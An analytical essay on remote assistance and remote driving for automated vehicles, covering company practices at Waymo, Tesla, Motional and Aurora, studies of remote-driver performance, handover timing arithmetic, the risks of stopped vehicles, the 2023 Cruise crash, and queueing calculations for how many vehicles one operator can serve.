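Aurora is a good test of the claim because its driverless trucks do the job in the example with specialists who can only advise. Interiano says a specialist would supply context at an unusual road closure, for instance. Hans and Walter prefer a remote driver for such third-layer problems, but a company can evidently run these trucks on advice alone. It is harder to tell how well this works, because Aurora does not say how often a truck pulls off the road and waits for a crew. If that happens at every complicated work zone, Hans and Walter would be right about the drawbacks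 of relying on advice, though wrong to suggest that trucks need more. They concede in their conclusion that trucking may not need full remote driving, which seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

The claim also assumes that assistance starts from a standstill. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the ADS may request context early, even when it can confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers, so these requests are hardly a last resort. Motional's service fits the assumption better, since its vehicles typically request help when they are stationary or moving very slowly.

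The need for help at temporary obstacles can also shrink. Motional told the senator that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the proportion was about 6 per cent, which the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether Motional's agents have less to do. But they suggest that the software now handles much of what once needed a person, as Hans and Walter expect to happen over time.

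The remote operator's task depends on whether the ADS lacks information or a driving skill. If cones close the left lane and the ADS can drive in the right one, advice from the operator is enough. If the diversion runs over unmarked gravel and the ADS cannot follow a road without lines, someone has to drive, either remotely or from the driver's seat. It is therefore fair to call assistance a "last resort" for an ADS with many gaps in its driving, but not for one that drives well and sometimes misreads a scene.

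Advising a vehicle is not always a lighter responsibility than driving it. Koopman notes that Waymo's assistants appear to have helped a car decide what colour a traffic light was. An assistant who answers that question isn't driving, but the answer can send the car into a junction. In Austin, a one-word answer led a car to proceed at a school bus.

### Where the network runs out

In the sixth layer, the advantage shifts to remote assistance. A remote driver needs a fast, steady video link throughout the drive, while an assistant helping a stationary vehicle can wait a few seconds for the picture to recover.

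In work from 2024, which their later paper summarises, Hans and Walter describe how gaps in network coverage split the operational design domain for remote driving into separate areas, which they call "ODD-Islands". For example, if a town has good coverage in two districts but none in the underpass between them, a remote driver could work in either district but could not take a vehicle from one to the other. An ADS can cross the underpass because it does not need the link to drive. Hans and Walter therefore suggest combining the two, with the ADS driving where the network is weak and a remote driver taking over where the traffic is difficult.

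The combination works as long as the two problems occur in different places. If the road works are in the underpass, the ADS cannot interpret them and the remote driver cannot connect to the vehicle, so a crew has to go out. The truck example has the same weakness, because coverage is most likely to be poor on its long highway stretches.

Hans and Walter's claim that an ADS does not suffer from this fragmentation holds for the driving software, but less so for a service built around it. Motional says in its letter that its vehicles go to a safe state when they lose the connection, while Waymo says its cars can drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over. A long dead zone could therefore also close a road to a service that relies on remote advice, although such a service would tolerate short gaps better than one that relies on remote driving. Aurora says it plans for its trucks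 to keep operating through network disruptions but gives no details.

Remote drivers also have to remember where coverage may be weak. Vay teaches its drivers where these areas are and shows them the current delay on the screen. If the delay passes a set threshold, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a driver who strays outside good coverage may end up with a stopped car in traffic.

### What remote drivers find hard

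Most research on remote driving uses simulators or closed tracks. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) instead analyses records from public streets, provided by theремote driving company Vay, which supported the study. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas from a remote station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver sat in the car. They drove only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour.

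The safety driver stepped in 183 times because of the remote driver's performance, or about once every 78 kilometres. Hans and Adamy left out interventions due to technical faults or other people's mistakes. They sorted the 183 interventions into braking late for a sign, failing to stop as a light turned red, reacting too late to other road users or obstacles, drifting out of the lane to the left or right, and a category for everything else.

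Most of these mistakes were mild. In 104 cases, other road users would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or the car would have committed a minor offence such as not stopping at a stop sign. Only two mistakes carried a significant chance of damage to the car, and in one of them the damage would have been minor, such as a scratch.

Practice made a large difference at first. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote driving experience needed significantly more interventions than the others, and the improvement levelled off at around 400 to 500 kilometres. The groups with 200 to 500 kilometres and 500 to 800 kilometres of experience did not differ significantly.

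Braking was the main difficulty. In a second set of data, 20 drivers covered 2,644 kilometres, some of it with nobody in the car, and braked harshly 558 times. They accelerated harshly more often, 979 times, but 11 of the 19 who answered a questionnaire called braking a challenge, and only a few said the same of accelerating. A remote driver doesn't feel the car slow down and has to judge speed and distance from a screen. Experienced drivers compensate, for example by lifting off the accelerator earlier than seems necessary or by lining up the stopping distance drawn on the screen with the stop line.

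Hans and colleagues found a similar curve in how quickly remote drivers got around the city. Their average speed improved mainly over the first 300 kilometres and settled from 400 kilometres at roughly 21 to 25 kilometres per hour. Drivers trained in detail on the particular area did better than those trained in other ways. However, speed is a weak measure of skill in a city because it depends heavily on traffic lights.

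The learning curve is the best-supported result in these studies, though it would be overstated if weaker trainees dropped out early. We don't know how remote driving compares with ordinary driving, because nobody had the same people drive the same streets from inside the car and counted how often the safety driver stepped in. The studies also had few drivers, who were aged 22 to 44 and keen on technology.

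These drivers are even less comparable to someone who supports a robotaxi. Vay's staff regularly drive whole journeys, whereas an operator who takes over from an ADS would drive only occasionally, for a short distance, in a situation the ADS could not handle. If each takeover covered 100 metres, the operator would need 2,000 of them to reach the 200 kilometres at which Vay's trainees began to settle down. A company that wants its operators to drive would have to give them that practice some other way.

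The truck example contains a better arrangement, in which a remote driver routinely takes every truck through the streets between the depot and the highway. The handover then happens at a known place, network coverage can be checked beforehand, and the driver practises daily. Hans and Walter do not argue for the arrangement on these grounds.

### Waymo and Tesla

Two companies with robotaxis on American streets have drawn the line between advice and driving in different places. Both described their practices in letters to Senator Markey in early 2026.

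Waymo describes a case in which its ADS delayed taking a path an agent had suggested because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path. Requests to agents range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to proposing a way around an obstacle, and agents need a separate certificate for each type. The average exchange takes "a matter of seconds" from request to answer.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

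Tesla's operators also start with advice. They can change a waypoint, restart a system, or nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards. If these all fail, they may take direct control as "the last resort", but only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and the ADS grants access. The software first checks the connection and the state of the car, and it limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

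Tesla uses remote driving as a last resort, whereas Hans and Walter would make advice the last resort. Tesla's design has a practical advantage, because a car stuck across a junction blocks everyone until somebody moves it. But the operator's job is harder than at Waymo. Agents at both companies have to understand the scene, but Tesla's sometimes also have to drive the car, a skill the company expects them to use rarely. Tesla gives its operators behind-the-wheel training and simulated cases.

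The other five companies told the senator that their staff cannot drive vehicles remotely. The way staff advise vehicles also differs among these companies. At May Mobility and Motional, the vehicle can propose a plan for the agent to approve, which must be quicker than drawing a path from scratch but may also tempt a tired agent to agree.

### What a speed cap does to delay

A speed cap shortens the distance a car travels before its video reaches the remote operator. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that distance is about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and about 4 metres at 30. Companies whose operators only advise the vehicle reported delays of this order to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds one way, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

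Braking widens the gap between the two speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second, which is firm braking but short of an emergency stop, needs about 2 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour and about 18 metres from 30.

The effect of delay on a collision can be seen by placing an obstacle exactly where the car would have stopped with no delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car that started at 10 miles per hour hits the obstacle at about 8, and one that started at 30 hits it at about 14, with three times the energy. The cap makes the collision milder but doesn't prevent it, and it guarantees that the car will never hit anything at more than 10 miles per hour under its own power. It also shortens the distance the car travels while the operator reacts, which takes about a second and so matters more than the network delay.

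The Las Vegas data seem to give only weak support for a low speed cap. Hans and Adamy report that when remote drivers braked late and hard for a stop sign or red light, they had been going faster than 12 miles per hour in 88.8 per cent of cases. But a car on a 35-mile-per-hour street approaches almost every stop sign faster than that, so the figure doesn't show that braking gets more difficult above 12 miles per hour.

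A speed cap also limits which problems a remote driver can solve. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, three miles of road without lane markings would take 18 minutes, with traffic building up behind. The cap therefore rules out remote driving on long stretches like this, where Hans and Walter most want it. On a fast road, a car moving that slowly is also a hazard. Tesla's rule suits short manoeuvres, such as clearing a junction or getting out of a tight corner in a car park.

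### Which remote roles to keep

Some researchers doubt that companies should use remote operators for all of these tasks. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, review the research on remote operation and criticise the assumption that a person at a desk can easily replace a safety driver in the vehicle. Two of the four, Bogg and Medojevic, also worked on the Birmingham exhibition-centre study. The four argue that a remote operator does a different job, with a delayed and sometimes unreliable link, divided attention, less understanding of the scene, a higher workload and less ability to step in on time. Some commercial plans nevertheless have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles.

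They conclude that some remote roles deserve further development and that companies should limit or avoid others. They want to replace the question of whether teleoperation is possible with "Under what conditions should we?" The paper is a review and adds no new measurements, and much of the research on remote driving available to it comes from simulators.

The companies' letters to the senator address the same worry as the review, though they predate it by two to three months. Zoox says its remote staff are not involved until the ADS sends a request and do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Waymo likewise says its requests are not meant to help avoid collisions. In effect, the companies say they do not use remote staff as substitutes for a safety driver.

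That is a good answer to the concern about stepping in on time. It is less convincing about whether the agent understands the scene, since an agent who first sees the road when the question arrives has the problem that Bogg and colleagues describe. Koopman is harsher and calls the industry's account of remote assistance a way to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early. Whether or not that is the motive, calling the work "assistance" gives little indication of how much harm a wrong answer can do.

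Both critics and sellers of remote driving question whether a remote operator has time to take over. Bogg and colleagues doubt that an operator can intervene in time, and Hans and Walter find that there is usually no time to hand over when moving traffic causes the problem. The least supported role is therefore the remote safety driver, who watches a vehicle at speed and has to catch its mistakes. Direct driving is better supported when the vehicle starts from a standstill and stays slow, or when trained people do it every day on streets where they know the network connection is reliable.

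## Slowing or stopping before the handover

How long a remote operator has to act depends on whether the vehicle holds its speed, slows down or stops completely before it asks for help. Whoever programs the ADS decides this in advance. Depending on that decision, the operator may have only a few seconds to deal with a given set of road works, or no deadline.

Several steps have to fit into the time available. An alert has to catch the operator's attention, and the workstation has to connect to the vehicle's cameras. The operator then looks at the scene, works out what is happening, decides what the vehicle should do and enters a command, which may be one button press or a path drawn on a map. The command then travels over the network to the vehicle, which has to act on it.

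Network delay is usually a small part of the total handover time. At the delays Motional reported, a round trip takes 0.38 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 5 metres. The operator needs much longer to understand the scene. According to the 2021 review by Mutzenich and colleagues, people grasp the gist of a scene within milliseconds, so an operator can tell almost at once that the screen shows a street with road works. It takes many seconds more to judge which cars are moving, how fast they are going and what they will do next.

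### A limit 100 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) when its ADS detects a lane layout 100 metres ahead that it cannot interpret. If the car holds its speed, it reaches that point in 100 ÷ 13.9 = 7.2 seconds.

If the car instead brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, to 15 kilometres per hour (4.2 metres per second), the braking takes (13.9 − 4.2) ÷ 2 = 4.9 seconds and covers 44 metres. The remaining 56 metres take another 13.5 seconds at that speed. The operator has about 18 seconds before the car reaches the limit.

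If the car brakes at the same rate to a standstill, it stops after 13.9 ÷ 2 = 6.9 seconds. By then it has travelled 13.9² ÷ (2 × 2) = 48 metres and is 52 metres short of the limit. Once the car has stopped, the distance to the obstacle no longer restricts how long the remote operator can take to respond.

These figures overstate the time available for a handover at speed, because the car also needs room to stop if the operator does not respond. At 50 kilometres per hour it needs 48 metres to brake gently, so it must start braking 3.7 seconds after it recognises the limit. At 15 kilometres per hour it can stop in just over 4 metres, so the operator has almost all of the 18 seconds.

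| Handover | Time until the car reaches the limit | Latest answer that avoids a stop |
|---|---|---|
| At speed, holding 50 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| After slowing to 15 km/h | About 18 s | About 17 s |
| After a full stop | No deadline from the obstacle | The car has already stopped, after about 7 s and 48 m |

A company could extend the 3.7 seconds by having the vehicle brake later and harder. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would give the operator 5.8 seconds, but it would also jolt standing passengers on a bus and give the driver behind less warning.

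### How long people need to understand a scene

These deadlines can be checked against measured takeover times, although most of the measurements come from people sitting in the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments in which drivers took over from automation, found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Results were similar for 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

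An average driver in the car could therefore only just meet the 3.7-second deadline. But takeover time is usually measured until the driver starts to steer or brake, which people can do before they understand the scene. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

The review by Mutzenich and colleagues lists several longer times. In one experiment, people watched clips of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the traffic from memory. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to place the other cars well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds. Drivers in other studies took around 8 seconds to notice a developing hazard, and around 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over in a simulator.

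Mutzenich and colleagues expect remote operators to need more time than drivers, who already have some sense of the road when the handover request comes. The people who watched the clips are probably the closest match to remote operators, since they also saw each scene on a monitor without seeing what led up to it. But they did not have to make a decision or send a command.

The review's only timings from remote operators come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on varied terrain, published in 2004. Operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned course had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not give a reason. These times may not apply to a city street with modern cameras, but the difference between them is more useful because it suggests that a request should include its cause. Some of the difference may arise because problems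 that the software cannot name are often harder for people too.

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, reports a newer experiment that timed remote assistance on roads. Eighteen participants aged 19 to 35 sat at a desk with three screens at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and answered requests about six recorded scenes, including junctions, narrow streets and road works in the rain. They used three methods in turn: telling the ADS whether what lay ahead was free road, a static object or a moving one; drawing a path; and tapping a series of waypoints.

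Participants took on average 28 seconds to classify the object, 34 to draw a path and 36 to set waypoints, measured from accepting a request to sending the answer. These differences could be due to chance. Classifying the object produced a significantly lower workload score than the other two methods, although participants rated all three as fairly undemanding. Some scenes, especially those with pedestrians or cyclists, took longer the first time.

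Even the shortest of these averages is well over the 17 seconds that the slow-down provides, and it excludes any network delay and the time needed to notice the alert. However, the participants were new to the work and became faster during the session. Waymo's much shorter average is plausible for trained agents who often answer a yes-or-no question. The Karlsruhe times are a better guide to how long an inexperienced operator needs in an unfamiliar scene, which is the situation a small service with part-time staff should plan for.

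In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) tested whether remote drivers benefit from extra lead time, during which they can watch the scene develop before taking control. In a simulator, 47 people took over a car in city traffic with different lead times, in simple and complex situations. Extra time helped most in the complex ones. Overlaying sensor data on the video also improved performance. A single handover time for a whole city would therefore be too short at a busy junction or longer than necessary on an empty street.

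Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that adding a rear-view picture to the forward camera worsened people's awareness of the scene. The rear view could still be essential for reversing or changing lanes, but an operator who has to respond within seconds may do better without it at first. Mutzenich also found that people were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a flat screen in a task that required a choice.

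What the operator does before the alert also matters. *Situation Awareness in RTO* (2026), a study of remote train operation, gave some participants a side task while they supervised a train. These participants were worse at recognising why the system had asked them to take over, but scored higher on a general test of situation awareness. The study suggests that the task kept them alert, but that they lost the first seconds after the request switching away from it. Companies that give operators extra work to prevent boredom should consider this delay, although nobody has yet shown the same effect with road vehicles.

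Almost all measurements of how long a driver needs to take over a moving road vehicle still come from drivers inside the vehicle. It would be sensible to treat these times as minimums for remote drivers. On that basis, a handover at 50 kilometres per hour with 100 metres to go is unsuitable for a remote operator. Slowing to 15 kilometres per hour gives a practised operator a fair chance of answering a simple question before the car stops, but less practised operators will often answer too late.

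### Why an assistant needs a still scene and a driver does not

Remote assistance usually begins from a standstill, partly because time is short. Another reason is that the assistant sends a single instruction, such as "use the left lane", and cannot correct the vehicle from moment to moment if the scene changes before the vehicle has carried it out.

A remote driver steers and brakes continuously, so they do not have to foresee the whole manoeuvre at the start and can respond when a pedestrian steps out halfway through. Hans and Walter therefore describe two ways of handing a vehicle to a remote driver. The automated driving system (ADS) can stop the vehicle first, or it can request a takeover on the move, before the vehicle reaches the difficult place. They think a takeover on the move suits a complex spot that recurs on the route. With a remote assistant, they argue, the vehicle always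 has to stop first.

They also list when a moving takeover would be safe as a question for future research. The remote controls have to match the vehicle's at the moment of transfer. If the car is halfway round a bend and the remote steering wheel points straight ahead, the car could lurch out of its lane. The driver also has to know exactly when control has passed. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025), but legal permission does not settle how to hand over control at speed.

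Remote operators can sometimes assist a vehicle while it is moving. In an experiment with motorway road works, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) had 23 people guide simulated vehicles that were travelling at about 120 kilometres per hour when they requested help. Each vehicle already had a path for the next 200 metres, about six seconds at that speed. The participant extended the path piece by piece for a total of 600 metres, while the ADS controlled the speed and avoided collisions. If the path ran out, the vehicle stopped and waited.

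This worked because the participants decided only where the vehicle should go, and the layout of the road works did not change while they were deciding. The ADS dealt with the moving cars. Hans and Walter's condition is therefore too strict. An assistant can help a moving vehicle as long as the relevant part of the scene stays still and the vehicle has a safe default if no answer comes. Waymo's early requests, which agents can answer while the car is still driving, seem to rely on the same conditions.

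The interface also affected how often the operator had to act. Choosing among paths that the system suggested took at least three inputs to cover the distance, compared with ten for drawing the path by hand at the standard zoom. Participants preferred choosing to drawing. The simulation showed that people can do the task, but it left out network delay and mistakes had no consequences, so it did not show that they can do it safely on a real motorway. Colley and colleagues accept an earlier argument by Cummings and others that remote operators should not be asked to take full control at high speed within seconds. Under that argument, a takeover becomes acceptable below 10 miles per hour or once the vehicle has reached the shoulder.

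*Multi-Stage Operation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a United States patent, describes a design between the moving and the static handover. Its flow chart pairs a distress call with a reduction in speed and a handover request, and remote driving begins only after a confirmation arrives. Slowing down while the operator gets ready would make the operator's task easier. The arithmetic above supports this idea, although a patent does not have to show that its design works.

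### Stop, then ask: a trial in Japan

Researchers at Nagoya University have chosen the static handover for small, cheap automated vehicles. In the February 2026 presentation *Challenges to implement autonomous mobility services using remote assistance*, Akagi explains that robotaxis now cost about as much as human drivers, which makes them hard to introduce where few people travel. The university's software already drives vehicles in services run by non-profit organisations in Kasugai and Shijonawate. A person on board still takes over at complex junctions, road works and a bus turning area, so these services cannot yet run without a driver.

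In the trial, a remote assistant does some of that person's work. The vehicle stops at stop lines and in front of obstacles, and requests help once it is stationary. It sends video, sound and the request over an ordinary 4G connection. The assistant responds by pressing one of four buttons. "Passable" lets the vehicle leave a stop line, "obstacle avoidance" lets it drive around something in its way, "slow" changes its speed and "stop" halts it. If the buttons are not enough, the assistant can drive the vehicle remotely.

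The design saves time at the last step, because pressing a button is quicker than drawing a path. It also has the vehicle stop at a stop line, where other drivers expect it to. A bus that stops halfway along a clear street because of a parked van may well surprise the drivers behind it. The two kinds of stop in the trial therefore carry different risks, even though they may look much the same on the assistant's screen.

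The assistant can still face deadlines when the vehicle is stationary. At a junction, a judgement that the way is passable holds only until the next car comes. A car 100 metres away travelling at 50 kilometres per hour arrives in 7.2 seconds, so the vehicle has to receive the command, pull away and clear the junction within that time. An assistant who hesitates for four seconds after judging the gap may send the vehicle into a gap that has closed. The vehicle would be much safer if its own sensors rechecked the junction before it moved, as in the laser-scanner test for Eiheiji.

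Akagi's slides show a coherent way to arrange the handover that suits slow vehicles on familiar routes, but they give no response times or error rates. Stopping at every line to ask would be much harder to justify on a busy bus route, where delays would build up and the assistant would get a request at every junction.

### Where a stopped vehicle is still in danger

How safe a stop is depends on where the vehicle stops and who is nearby, although the term "minimal risk condition" implies that any such stop is safe. Mutzenich and colleagues report that people in the industry disagree about whether a vehicle should stop in a line of traffic when nobody can take over. Stopped Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco junctions for long periods while they waited for human help.

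A car stopped in a live city lane mainly endangers the people who try to get past it, because cyclists move out into the next lane and drivers cross the centre line. Some of these stops are unnecessary. In a British trial that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, an automated vehicle stopped because it mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object. An operator can easily correct that mistake, but only after the drivers behind have had to brake.

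Stopping in the lane is far more dangerous on a motorway because of the higher speeds. A driver at 120 kilometres per hour who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 144 metres to stop, compared with about 33 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. The automated vehicle also takes longer to stop. Braking gently from 120 kilometres per hour, it needs almost 17 seconds and 280 metres, during which it becomes an increasingly slow obstacle in a fast lane. Stopping on a hard shoulder avoids much of this danger, but road works, where an ADS is likely to need help, often remove the shoulder. In the simulation by Colley and colleagues, other vehicles were not allowed to overtake within the road works, so a single unanswered request would block the lane.

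Stopping on the rails at a level crossing can be fatal. American federal rules require crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds of warning before a through train arrives, but the participants in Karlsruhe needed 28 seconds or more to answer a request. If a vehicle stopped on the track just as the lights began to flash and then waited for permission to continue, the train could arrive before the operator answered. The ADS should not enter a crossing until there is room on the far side, and if it is already on the rails, it has to clear them before requesting assistance.

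A stop that is safe for a vehicle's passengers can still put other people at risk. If the vehicle blocks a fire station exit or a narrow street that an ambulance needs, the delay may harm people several kilometres away. The operator may not see the ambulance on the cameras until it is directly behind the vehicle. One operator may be able to clear one blockage quickly, but the power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stranded many robotaxis at once.

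Passengers may find an unexplained stop frightening, particularly at night or with traffic passing close by. A frightened passenger may step out into the road, turning a minor software problem into a serious danger. Nick and Deml (2025), in *The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, note that German law requires the operator to contact passengers after a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is sensible, but the operator also has to deal with the traffic problem. In the Eiheiji drill, the conversation with passengers took more than two minutes. That is acceptable on a closed path, but in a live lane someone may have to choose between reassuring the passengers and moving the vehicle.

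A recorded message would help because it can tell passengers within a second or two that the vehicle has stopped on purpose and that they should stay seated. It cannot answer their questions, but an operator who has not yet understood the scene could not answer them either.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

An automatic manoeuvre can also cause harm directly. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over while she was underneath it.

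California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to its order, the car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) during the second movement and reached 7 miles per hour before its final stop, with the woman still underneath.

According to Cruise's recall report to the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. After a side collision, it was programmed in some circumstances to move the car out of the traffic lane instead of keeping it where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software keeps the car stationary after a crash like this one.

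A remote operator had no realistic chance of preventing the second movement. A car travelling at no more than 7 miles per hour needs at least two seconds to cover 6 metres, or about four if it speeds up and slows down evenly. In that time the operator would have had to notice the alert, open the video, understand what had happened and order the car to stay still. Even drivers sitting in the car take almost three seconds on average to take over.

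The first stop was the right response, but the vehicle then moved again to pull over, which caused the harm. The programmers' general rule was reasonable, because pulling over is normally a good way to clear a live lane. But the rule depended on the software correctly identifying the type of crash, and it gave nobody a chance to check.

A rule that the car must stay still after any contact until a remote operator has checked the scene would have prevented the dragging, provided the operator could tell what had happened. Outward-facing cameras may not show someone under the car, so the operator would need a recording of the seconds before the impact, like the video that Waymo's agents can rewind. The operator would also need a firm instruction not to move the car while anyone involved is unaccounted for. The rule would cause some extra blockages after harmless bumps, which seems acceptable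 on a city street. Staying still on a level crossing could be disastrous, so the rule would need an exception there, and the software would again have to detect when that exception applied.

### Buying time without stopping in the wrong place

Companies can give operators more time by having the vehicle request help earlier. If an answer takes 30 seconds, a car that stays at 50 kilometres per hour must send its request about 465 metres before the limit to leave room for a gentle stop. If it slows to 15 kilometres per hour as soon as it sends the request, 153 metres are enough. Colley and colleagues take 200 metres as the minimum range for a laser sensor, so on a straight road current equipment can cover the shorter distance but not the longer one. A bend or a parked lorry can reduce the view to much less than either distance. A map can warn of known problems, such as road works that another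 vehicle has already passed, before any sensor detects them.

Earlier requests take up operators' attention, and many of them, as at Waymo, turn out not to need a person. Bogg and Birrell, at Coventry University, tested a display that showed how long a vehicle had been stationary and alerted the operator only after ten seconds, which reduced unnecessary interventions. That delay is sensible when a vehicle is probably waiting for a traffic light, but it would be too long in a live lane with traffic closing in behind. The delay before an alert should therefore depend on where the vehicle has stopped.

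Slowing instead of stopping avoids leaving a stationary obstacle in the road, but the time it saves for the traffic behind is only modest. If the operator's answer takes 30 seconds and the car then accelerates as gently as it braked, a full stop delays the car by 30 seconds compared with driving on at 50 kilometres per hour, while slowing to 15 delays it by about 21. The greater benefit is that a quick answer lets the car continue without standing still. The method is unsuitable on a motorway, where a car at 15 kilometres per hour is almost as dangerous as a stationary one. It is also unsuitable when the software cannot determine whether the road immediately ahead is clear, because the car should then be stationary.

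A service can also plan where its vehicles stop, since neither an earlier request nor a lower speed guarantees a suitable location. Before the service opens, a shuttle company can mark bus bays, lay-bys and wide stretches of road on its map, along with places where the vehicle must never stop, such as level crossings and fire station exits. An operator who knows these places has less to work out when a request arrives. A vehicle that regularly needs help at the same junction could stop in a bay before it, or hand over to a remote driver at that point while still moving. BASt's *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), from Germany's federal road research institute, points out that remote operation is impossible without a connection, so a bay with no mobile signal is a poor place to wait for help.

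Where such places do not exist, a company can choose a different route or ask the road authority to build refuges. At 15 kilometres per hour a car covers 250 metres in a minute, so with bays at that spacing it would reach the next one within a minute. A bay helps only if the car reaches it before the problem and no other vehicle, such as a delivery van, is parked in it. Refuges are a realistic option for a bus line or a shuttle with a few kilometres of route, but a robotaxi company serving a whole city has to rely mostly on existing kerbs.

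On this evidence, the best arrangement for ordinary city streets is for the vehicle to slow down as it sends its request, state the cause in the request, and continue towards a suitable stopping place if no answer has arrived. It should stop at once if it cannot tell whether the way ahead is clear, and after a collision it should stay where it is until somebody has reviewed the video. The evidence consists of arithmetic, small laboratory studies and one very serious crash, and nobody has yet compared the alternatives in a running service.

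Such a comparison would also have to record how long each request waits before an operator accepts it. The Karlsruhe participants had nothing else to do when a request appeared. If an operator is busy with another vehicle for ten seconds, more than half of the 17 seconds that slowing down provides are gone before the operator looks at the scene.

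## What the number of vehicles per operator measures

How long a request waits depends on how many other vehicles share the operator and how much of the operator's time each one takes. Companies usually summarize this with the vehicles-per-operator ratio, the number of vehicles in service divided by the number of remote operators on duty. The ratio leaves out what the operator does for each vehicle, so a job with a ratio of 40 can be frantic or dull.

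### Watching vehicles or answering their requests

People in the industry use "one to many" for two different services. In one of them, continuous watching, the operator has to notice trouble unaided, so every added vehicle takes some attention even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an operator needs three seconds to look over each vehicle's video. With ten vehicles, the operator checks each one every 30 seconds, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 400 metres between checks. With 20 vehicles, the time between checks doubles to a minute and the distance to about 800 metres. In both cases, checking the videos leaves the operator no time to help any of the vehicles.

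When operators help only on request, a vehicle that drives without trouble takes none of their time. According to Tesla's letter to the senator, its operators monitor a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. Waymo's agents answer one car and then return to a shared pool to wait for a request from another.

Some services combine monitoring with other tasks. Zoox's staff also answer requests, and the Eiheiji operator, who handles up to three carts, also starts every departure. A fourth cart at Eiheiji would add work at fixed times each hour, while one more robotaxi served on request might add none all day. Arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how many vehicles a person can serve on request, but only experiments can show how many a person can monitor.

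### Fan-out and utilisation

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person could keep going. It compares the time a robot can work alone with the time it needs from the person:

fan-out = (time alone + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If each vehicle in a service sends one request an hour and the operator needs one minute to deal with it, the vehicle drives alone for the other 59 minutes. The fan-out is then (59 + 1) ÷ 1 = 60. The interaction time, here one minute, has to cover everything from accepting the request to being free for the next one, including the seconds the operator spends working out what is happening in the scene.

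A fan-out of 60 is an upper limit and would make a poor staffing plan. Sixty vehicles would occupy the operator for every minute of the hour, and nobody would wait only if the vehicles asked for help strictly in turn. Real requests come irregularly, so the operator needs spare time to absorb the bunches. Utilisation, the share of an operator's time that requests take up, shows how much is left:

utilisation = vehicles × requests per hour × hours per request ÷ operators

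With 40 vehicles and one operator, this is 40 × 1 × 1/60 ÷ 1, or 67 per cent. The Eiheiji consortium's estimate that departures take up a quarter of the operator's time is the same kind of figure.

Queueing theory, the branch of mathematics that call centres use to plan staffing, can be used to calculate waiting time from utilisation. The simplest version assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. For a single operator, the average wait is then utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average handling time. At 67 per cent utilisation, the operator is idle for a third of the shift, but the average request still waits two minutes, twice as long as it takes to handle.

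The formula slightly overestimates the wait for a small fleet, because a vehicle that is already waiting sends no further requests. If each vehicle instead drives for an average of an hour between requests, the wait for 40 vehicles is about a minute and a half, which is still a long time to be stopped in a live lane.

### Ten operators with the same ratio

If ten operators share 400 vehicles, the ratio is still 40 and each operator is still busy 67 per cent of the time, but the average wait falls to about three seconds. A request waits only if all ten operators are busy at once, which happens about 17 per cent of the time.

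With one operator for 40 vehicles, 63 per cent of requests wait longer than ten seconds before anyone looks at them, compared with 10 per cent with ten operators for 400 vehicles. This difference determines whether a vehicle can request help while it is still moving. In the earlier example, when the car slows to 15 kilometres per hour, its operator has about 17 seconds before it has to stop. A small shuttle company therefore cannot copy a large robotaxi company's ratio and expect the same service.

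A company loses part of this advantage if its operators cannot all answer the same questions, as at Waymo, which has separate certificates. If five of the ten operators in the example could answer only one half of the requests, and the other five only the other half, the average wait would rise from 3 seconds to about 12, even though no operator would be working harder.

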